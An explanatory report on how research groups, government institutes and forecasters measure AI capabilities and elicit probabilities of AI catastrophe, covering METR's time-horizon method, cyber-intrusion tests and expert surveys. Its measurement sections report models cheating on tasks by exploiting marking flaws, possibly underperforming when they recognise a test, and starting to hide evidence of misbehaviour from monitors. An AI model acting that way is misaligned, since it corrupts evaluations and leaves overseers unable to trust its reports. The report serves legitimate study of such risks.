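# How organisations forecast and prepare for catastrophic risks from advanced AI

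## The organisations and their work

Research groups, government institutes, think tanks, companies and charitable funders are trying to work out how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe and to prepare a response. They test AI systems, ask experts for probabilities, write scenarios, estimate losses, and draw up and rehearse plans. The field is small and young, though some of its methods date from the early Cold War.

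The main customers for this work are governments. They must decide now what to set up, such as a monitoring office or the legal power to have an AI system shut down, to prepare for events that have never happened and that experts disagree widely about whether to expect. Experts also disagree about when an earlier milestone will arrive: artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, gathered the current estimates. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. Prediction markets, and models that extrapolate computing power and investment, centre on the 2030s. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform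 humans at every task, 13 years earlier than the median in the previous year's survey.

Differing definitions of AGI account for some of this spread but not all of it. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data in front of them, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and about risk. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it. It serves better as a map of the debate than as fresh evidence.)

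### Basic terms

A *catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, very large economic loss or lasting loss of human control. One example is the risk that a pathogen AI helped to design kills millions of people. Studies use different thresholds, so readers need to check what each study counted before comparing figures.

*Deep uncertainty* means that the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how events unfold, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. Flood planners can estimate how often a river will flood because they have decades of measurements. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, and specialists disagree even about the sequence of events that would lead to one.

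A *forecast* states a probability or date for a defined event. To give an invented example, "there is a 5% chance that an AI-enabled attack blacks out a European capital before 2030" is a forecast, while "AI attacks are a growing threat" is only an opinion. A *scenario* describes one possible future in detail, and planners use it with or without a probability. The best-known example is AI 2027, a narrative of very fast AI progress with two endings, one in which humans lose control and another in which there is a coordinated slowdown.

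*Preparation* means building knowledge, plans and response capabilities while AI development continues. A response capability is something a government or company must be able to do in a crisis, such as containing a system. In a recent example of preparation, the US Office of the National Cyber Director, National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed on 2 December 2026 that AI developers had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, but they want government and industry to harden digital systems before such AI capabilities become common.

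### Who does what

Two American non-profits do much of the measuring. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. According to METR's *Why donate?*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed the danger from misaligned agents that AI companies use internally. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it makes heavy use of free access to models. Epoch AI compiles data on computing power, data centres and test scores. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave it $22.7 million in October 2026 alone.

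Governments have their own testers. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has changed its name twice and is now the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new name follows an executive order of late September 2026, in which President Trump told federal departments to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". For now, the new term covers the same technologies as the old one, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*. Researchers, however, use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities.

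CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and as of November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its assessments of AI models, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said anonymously that the centre now reports informally to a White House office. Critics fear political pressure on its findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it more money. Either way, forecasters and planners outside government cannot use assessments that the centre does not publish.

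Sentinel works on a much shorter time scale than the other organisations. Its forecasters come from Samotsvety, a group known for its record in forecasting competitions. They watch current events and estimate the chance that any of them escalates into a global catastrophe. When the chance looks high enough, they alert an emergency response team and then the public. The founders took the idea from VaccinateCA, an independent group that told Californians where to find Covid vaccines.

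| Body | Product | Main users | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests of AI agents; risk assessments of AI companies | Forecasters, AI companies, governments | Foundations and private donors, the UK AI Security Institute, a small European AI Office contract |
| Epoch AI | Data and trends on computing power, data centres and test scores | Forecasters, governments, journalists | Donors, with large grants from Coefficient Giving |
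| Forecasting Research Institute | Surveys and tournaments that compare experts with superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) | Policymakers, funders, researchers | Philanthropic grants |
| AI Futures Project | AI 2027 and later scenarios; a model of AI timelines; tabletop exercises | Policymakers, AI researchers, the press | Donations |
| Metaculus | A public website where forecasters answer defined questions | Researchers, the public, bodies that commission questions | Grants and paid projects |
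| UK AI Security Institute | Model tests; research on safeguards | UK ministers and officials, AI companies | UK government |
| CAISSI | Model tests; voluntary guidelines | US agencies, AI companies | US government |
| RAND | Policy studies and games | US government | Government contracts; gifts and grants for its AI centre |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Advice on extreme risks | UK government | Philanthropic grants |
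| Institute for Progress | Proposals on science and technology policy | US Congress and agencies | Philanthropic grants |
| Sentinel | Newsletter with probabilities; emergency response team | The public and its own response team | No funder listed on its home page |
| Company preparedness teams (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind) | Capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that should trigger set safety measures); tests before release | The company's own management | The company |
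| Funders (Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy) | Grants | Non-profits such as METR and Epoch AI | Wealthy donors |

The people who forecast AI timelines are closely connected. The AI Futures Project uses METR's measurements in its timelines model, and Sarma and colleagues thank the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, for his comments on their study. Their main finding is that surveys, prediction markets and computing models have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and they treat this agreement between independent methods as a stronger signal than any one method could give. Although the methods differ, many of the people who use them read the same data and one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no such connections.

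### From measurement to exercise: the case of cyberattack

These organisations depend on one another's work, for example when a government fears that criminals or a hostile state will use AI to break into the computers that run its power grid.

An organisation preparing for these risks first needs to know what AI models can do. A tester can give a model access to a practice network with known weaknesses and record how far into it the model gets. NIST has assigned CAISI to lead unclassified tests of AI capabilities in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. METR's time horizon gives a more general indication of capability. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Developers sometimes report new capabilities themselves, as they did with the cryptographic discoveries.

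A test measures what one model can do today under laboratory conditions. The government also needs forecasts of when that skill will reach criminals and how likely serious damage is. The US agencies that issued the December statement expect AI capabilities to spread to cybercriminals and adversaries, but in The Paypers' account they give neither a date nor a probability, so planners cannot do much with the forecast. Sentinel, which watches for cyberattacks among other events, does estimate the probability of escalation. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who knows an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. They propose asking forecasters conditional questions instead, about how likely the event is if the government takes that action and how likely it is if the government does not.

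Unlike a numerical forecast, a scenario specifies who attacks, what fails first, and who has to decide. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July 2026 tabletop exercise in which US representatives talked through their decisions as a simulated crisis over Taiwan unfolded, with Chinese attacks on American infrastructure. Sarma and colleagues also use Taiwan as an example. Defence planners prepare for such a crisis even if they think it unlikely, because it is plausible, the consequences would be grave, and a response takes work to develop.

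The closest thing to a template for a response plan is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. *Key Practices* covers incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and excludes actions that an attacker directed. It is therefore poorly suited to the power-grid concern. A gang that uses an AI system to attack an electricity company is committing ordinary cybercrime with a new tool, and the company would turn to older guidance on cyber incidents.

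In May 2026, NIST held a workshop for more than 400 people on AI incidents, including attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse. NIST's tasks from the discussion include updating its general guidelines for cyber incident response, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The federal AI Action Plan, quoted in Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026), had already called for adding AI to existing incident-response doctrine so that a failure does as little harm as possible to critical services.

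Officials use exercises to test whether their plans work. CISA held its first AI incident exercise with private companies in 2024, a four-hour simulation of a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. In NATO's far larger Cyber Coalition 2026, some 1,800 soldiers and civilians from 29 member states and five partners spent seven days defending digital versions of their own countries against a team of NATO hackers. Ireland brought 18 people from its electricity company, and one of its two teams lost control of the virtual grid for 10 or 15 minutes before regaining it. However, The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) describes AI as "oddly peripheral to the action".

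Some of that may not matter, since engineers have to restore a grid whether a person or an AI took it down. But it would matter a lot if AI let attackers strike many more targets at once or move faster than people can respond, and an exercise that gives AI only a minor role won't show whether it could. When a team fails, planners learn which response capability is missing and testers learn what to measure next.

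### Origins

Several of these tools come from RAND, which began in the 1940s as a research project for the US Air Force. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method there in the early 1950s. Experts answer a question separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers, over several rounds. The aim is to pool their judgement without letting the most senior or loudest person decide the answer. An early panel estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American munitions output by a given amount. Like an AI catastrophe, such an attack had never happened. Herman Kahn, another RAND analyst, made written scenarios a standard way of thinking about nuclear war.

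The study of catastrophe as a subject in its own right began later, in universities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Its researchers studied global catastrophic risks of all kinds, including natural ones, and came to see future technologies, above all AI, as the greatest danger. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024 after years of friction between it and the philosophy faculty. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic and is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2018 researchers from both institutions, with partners in technology companies and security think tanks, published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an early attempt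 to forecast AI-enabled attacks, including cyberattacks, and propose defences.

### Three stances

Some people would prepare by building knowledge, plans and response capabilities while AI development continues. Others doubt that anyone can prepare in time for the most capable systems, and would pause or deliberately slow their development. A third group considers the catastrophic scenarios too speculative or too unlikely to deserve special effort, and would put the money and attention elsewhere.

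A person or organisation can combine different positions on AI risk. The AI Futures Project prepares for AI risks by running tabletop exercises, and in July 2026 it also published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which calls for slowing AI research. Someone else might consider human extinction by AI a fantasy and still want electricity companies to practise for an AI-enabled attack.

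## Measuring what AI systems can do

Planners need to know what AI models can do today and roughly when they will be able to do more. Ordinary test scores are little help in predicting when. Models soon master each benchmark (a standard set of test problems), and its harder replacement uses a different scale, so the results can't be plotted as a single trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR got around this in 2025 by pooling easy and hard sets of tasks and grading every task by how long a skilled human takes to do it. GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, can then be plotted on the same chart as a model that writes complex programs.

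### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by choosing tasks, most of them in software engineering. The original suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps from a programmer's working day that took between one and 30 seconds. The suite also included much longer tasks from RE-Bench, a set of research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in its *Time Horizon 1.1* update of January 2026.

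METR times skilled people doing the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks with no usable human attempt, it estimates how long a person would take.

Next, the model tries each task several times, using software that lets it run commands and edit files. Each attempt is scored, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, in which the chance of success, p, falls as the tasks get longer:

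p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and equals h × 2^(−1.39/β). For example, a hypothetical model with an h of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 would succeed at half of 12-hour tasks, but would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 2.4 hours or less.

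Finally, METR plots the leading models' horizons against their release dates, on a scale where each step up doubles the horizon, and fits a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time.

The hours in the result are the time a human would need for the task, and a model that completes a 12-hour task usually finishes far sooner. People often misread the result as the number of hours an AI system can work unattended, and METR researcher Thomas Kwa responded to misinterpretations of this kind in a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations. The tasks have clear instructions and clear answers, unlike much of the work in a laboratory or a ministry.

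### Latest values and an extrapolation

Understanding AI lists METR's values up to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR has since tested stronger models but does not trust those results.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
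| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours; METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Tested June 2026 | 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on the treatment of cheating; METR does not consider either figure robust |

Suppose a planner wants to know when an AI system will be able to do a month's work, about 167 hours. That is 3.8 doublings (log₂ of 167/12) from the February 2026 level of 12 hours. METR's January update gives a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024 and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Later estimates are about four months. The table below illustrates the dates these doubling times imply. It also uses both ends of METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 (5.3 to 66 hours), as reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an essay by a METR staff member.

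| Starting horizon, February 2026 | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | April 2027 | October 2027 | October 2028 |
| 12 hours | January 2027 | May 2027 | February 2028 |
| 66 hours | June 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |

Changing only the fitting window moves the date by 13 months. A short window reflects how companies build models now, but it contains few models, and the newest and worst-measured of them strongly affect the slope. When METR first noticed a possible speed-up in 2024, it had data on six models. A long window has more data, but most of it predates reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

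Uncertainty about the starting point matters just as much. It moves the date by ten months if the doubling time is 89 days, and by two years if it is 196 days. If the invented slope above were right, a planner who also wanted 80% reliability would have to add more than two doublings.

Some evidence favours the shorter window. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several straight lines and upward-bending curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. The 196-day figure therefore looks too slow for recent progress. These results do not show whether the faster pace will last, and METR's current suite could not confirm a 167-hour horizon if a model reached one.

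### How measurement fails

The immediate problem is a shortage of long tasks. METR's original suite had 14 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and the January update raised that to 31. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. When there are too few, the confidence interval becomes very wide, which is how METR noticed the problem.

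Longer tasks are expensive to make. Timing three people on a single 167-hour task would take about 500 hours of expert labour, and the suite would need many such tasks. METR (2025) reported in November that it was already working on longer tasks.

Cheating causes a different kind of error, because a model that finds a flaw in the marking or comes across the answer can pass without doing the work. In its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR (2026) warned that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. The result was 11 hours if cheating runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Neither figure is a good estimate, since some of those runs might have succeeded without cheating and others would have failed.

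METR catches cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes while it works. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, along with a version of the model that METR calls "railfree". There is far too much text for people to read, so METR also uses AI systems to review it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits AI review of GPT-5's reasoning with finding many cases of cheating. A tester who saw only the final answers would have missed some of these cases and given the model too high a score.

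Companies' own tests also stop being useful once models pass them. By the time of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Claude had passed most of the company's tests of whether it could do AI research on its own. Anthropic turned to a survey of 16 staff, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recounts. In its May review, METR (2026) concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

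METR had run a randomised trial, which should give better evidence than a survey. The trial randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI tools and compared completion times. Early-2025 models slowed experienced open-source developers down. A follow-up suggested that newer models speed developers up, but METR (2026) called the method unreliable in a February progress report. Some developers declined to take part, or held back work that they expected AI to speed up, so the raw data probably understate the benefit. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on any one task a poor measure of the speedup.

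The last problem is models that recognise when they are being tested. Such a model could behave well only because it thinks it is being watched, or underperform to look harmless. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 raised the possibility that this awareness weakens test results. The main check is again the model's written reasoning, which may mention the test. For GPT-5, METR used this reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a checklist to judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. This check fails if models stop writing down what they are doing. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged companies to treat the tools that record the systems' activity as critical security infrastructure.

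### What the government institutes add

The British and American institutes test models before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. They can also study dangers that an outside group would struggle to test safely or discuss in public, such as whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so it can share its findings with ministers before publishing them.

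In cybersecurity, the UK institute uses a measure much like METR's. It grades tasks by how long they take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, and in May it reported that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had exceeded both trends. Plans based on the November estimate would have relied on a growth rate that was out of date within months.

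A model that can do longer separate tasks may still be unable to carry out a whole attack, so the institute built a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. It gave successive models the same budget of 10 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged about 16. Mythos Preview, tested in April 2026, averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts.

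The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against a model. The results are therefore good evidence that a model can take over a weakly defended network once it has a foothold, but much weaker evidence that it could do the same to an electricity company with a competent security team. Unlike a time horizon, the results also show planners the step where each model got stuck and where a defender might stop it.

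The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models outscored PhD-level experts on questions about what had gone wrong in a biology experiment. Good advice may not be enough for a novice to carry out an experiment, so the institute has also studied how novices perform in a real laboratory with AI help.

The US institute runs unclassified tests in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and also assesses foreign models. In May 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was about eight months behind the leading American models. Such estimates help predict when dangerous capabilities will spread beyond the companies that first develop them.

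The same month, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Companies often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure what a model can do even on tasks it would normally refuse.

### The pace of progress inside Anthropic

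A trend line can quickly become useless if AI speeds up AI research, because better models would help build their successors sooner than past growth suggests. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 looking for this effect. It published the results on 5 November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

The assessment relies heavily on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI built to combine many benchmarks, including old ones that today's models have mastered. A statistical model gives each AI model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, and adjusts both to best fit the results. An AI model that did well on hard benchmarks scores higher than one that did equally well on easy ones. Benchmarks taken by some of the same models can be placed on one scale, so Epoch AI can compare models that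 never took the same test. The units are arbitrary (GPT-5 is set at 150), but the growth in points per year measures the pace of progress.

Anthropic keeps its own version, which includes scores for models it has not released. Using that version, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain the change. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but is very uncertain about this figure, and thinks other causes played a large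 part in late 2025.

The doubling is an uncertain estimate. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It also depends heavily on unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR added newer models. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Forecasters working only from public models would have missed much of the change.

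METR also acknowledges that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real improvement, and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. But that period already includes the first reasoning models, which Epoch AI credits with the earlier acceleration.

The 80% is harder to assess than the doubling. METR ruled out one rival explanation and found that interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace. But in informal Slack polls, staff estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, which METR considers very weak evidence. Individual output is also a poor guide to a company's progress, since people working faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

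Earlier in 2026, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times what it then observed. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessing that a 40-fold speed-up of labour would far more than double progress. If METR's estimate of the overall pace is right, Anthropic probably overestimated the gain required.

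The strongest evidence may not be public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe much of what was missing. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR had access to scores for internal models, data on computing power and staffing, and about 15 interviews. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster.

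So readers have to take a good deal on trust. In METR's favour, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

In September 2026, weeks before METR published, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its progress attributable to AI. METR's doubling covers all causes, so the two findings are closer than they look. If AI accounts for 80% of the added speed, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.8. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) infers a factor of 1.7. On METR's central estimates, Anthropic's statement could still have been true in October, but the interval reaches 3, so it could also have been wrong.

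METR disagreed more clearly with Anthropic's earlier risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR said that the public version of that August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

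METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of its pace.

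## Asking experts and forecasters for probabilities

A longer time horizon is evidence that AI systems can do more, but it doesn't measure how likely one of these systems, or somebody using one, is to cause a catastrophe. There are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a base rate (the frequency of similar events), so researchers ask people for their judgement, and most of their methods aim to make that judgement more careful.

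### How researchers elicit a probability

Organisations start by writing a question that can resolve, meaning that anyone could check the outcome on a set date, such as "Will AI kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100?" Such questions are harder to write than they look. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), the non-profit behind most of the studies below, asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median answer was a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. This did not count, according to FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, because Anthropic had already released the models. Someone who saw only the headline probability could easily think the event had happened.

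Some outcomes have no agreed test. For these, FRI asks people to predict a later verdict, such as whether more than half of its panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The question can then be settled, but forecasters have to predict other people's opinions as well as the technology.

Next, the researchers choose a panel. Domain experts know how an attack or a failure might unfold, while superforecasters have practice in estimating probabilities from incomplete evidence. Members usually explain their estimates, and in many designs they can revise them after reading the other members' answers, as in RAND's Delphi method.

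The researchers also want people to try hard and answer honestly. For questions that resolve soon, they can use a scoring rule such as the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who believes the chance is 70% does best on average by saying 70%. Questions about distant dates such as 2100 resolve too late to reward forecasters for accuracy, so FRI has used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other forecasters will say.

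| Format | How it works | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off survey | Many people answer once, without seeing one another's answers | Cheap, large and free of group pressure | Little thought goes into each answer, and nobody corrects a misread question |
| Delphi study | A panel answers, reads anonymous answers and reasons, and revises over several rounds | Clears up misunderstandings and reduces the influence of status | Members may drift towards the majority without good reason |
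| Standing panel | The same people answer new and repeated questions for years | Shows whether views have changed, and builds up an accuracy record | Expensive, and members drop out |
| Tournament | Forecasters compete for scores or prizes, often in teams | Rewards accuracy and effort | Cannot reward accuracy directly on distant events |

A ministry can use a survey to get a quick picture of opinion in a large field. To learn whether experts are becoming more worried, it needs to question the same panel over time, since two surveys a year apart may give different results only because different people replied.

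### Combining the answers

Suppose five panellists put the chance of some catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 40%. Their mean is 10.5%, their median is 2%, and the geometric mean of odds gives about 2.3%. The same five estimates can therefore produce results that differ fivefold, depending on how they are summarised.

The mean is the right summary for a planner who thinks one of the five panel members is right but has no idea which, because it gives each answer a weight of one fifth. About three quarters of the 10.5% comes from the most worried member, who said 40%, so the mean is only as reliable as that person's estimate.

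The median is the middle answer, however far away the others are. If the 40% answer became 90%, the median would still be 2%. Using the median is sensible if extreme answers mostly come from carelessness or misreading the question, but a bad choice if the person who answered 40% knows something the others don't.

For the geometric mean of odds, each probability p is first turned into odds, p/(1 − p). The n odds are multiplied together, and the nth root of the product is turned back into a probability:

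o = [p₁/(1 − p₁) × … × pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^(1/n), and then p = o/(1 + o)

On this scale, the step from 0.1% to 1% is about as large as the step from 1% to 10%. The scale suits a planner who thinks each answer sums up a body of evidence, since evidence multiplies odds. Its weakness is that one very low answer can change the result substantially. If the lowest answer fell from 0.1% to 0.001%, the result would drop from 2.3% to 0.9%, while the mean would hardly change. A single answer of zero makes the result zero. Few people can tell 0.1% from 0.001% by introspection.

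None of these figures shows how much the panel disagrees. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributed roughly half of the variation in forecasts from FRI's standing panel to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. A planner should ask for the spread of forecasts as well as the summary figure, and should check whether that figure is a median or a mean. FRI mostly publishes medians, while the largest Delphi study of AI risks published means.

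### Experts against superforecasters

FRI ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, according to a post that Bridget Williams wrote with FRI, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They worked through four stages, refining their forecasts and reasons in teams, with prizes for good reasons and reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030. Rose Hadshar, also writing with FRI, gives the median forecasts on AI:

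| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is about six times the superforecasters', and their estimate for extinction is about eight times as high. A gap remained after months of debate, even though participants could win prizes for persuading others.

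Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only a little of the gap between superforecasters and experts. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times before.

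The reciprocal scores seem to favour the superforecasters. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of risk, and the top fifth of AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, below the superforecasters' overall median. But that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters also scored well mainly because they predicted one another well. They are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so a high score may show only that someone knows the group's opinions.

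The two groups were closer on what to do. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential catastrophe. The superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried again with an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI worked together to find out why they disagreed and what evidence would change their minds. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) reports that the concerned group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other. FRI had picked people for their disagreement, so the gap is weak evidence about opinion in general.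 But if these people had disagreed only because they had not heard each other's arguments, weeks of structured discussion should have narrowed the gap. Some of the disagreement may be about timing, since some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over the next 1,000 years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024).

### The standing panel in 2026

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public since mid-2025. In May and June 2026 FRI asked them to imagine two worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year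 period:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid-progress scenario, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, so AI would account for most of the danger. Slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk fivefold, because forecasters who imagine very rapid progress may also imagine fiercer competition and weaker regulation, which a policy that slowed progress might not change.

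FRI also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Here superforecasters gave the highest median probability, at 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. So superforecasters expect serious accidents and attacks, but doubt that these will grow to kill a tenth of humanity.

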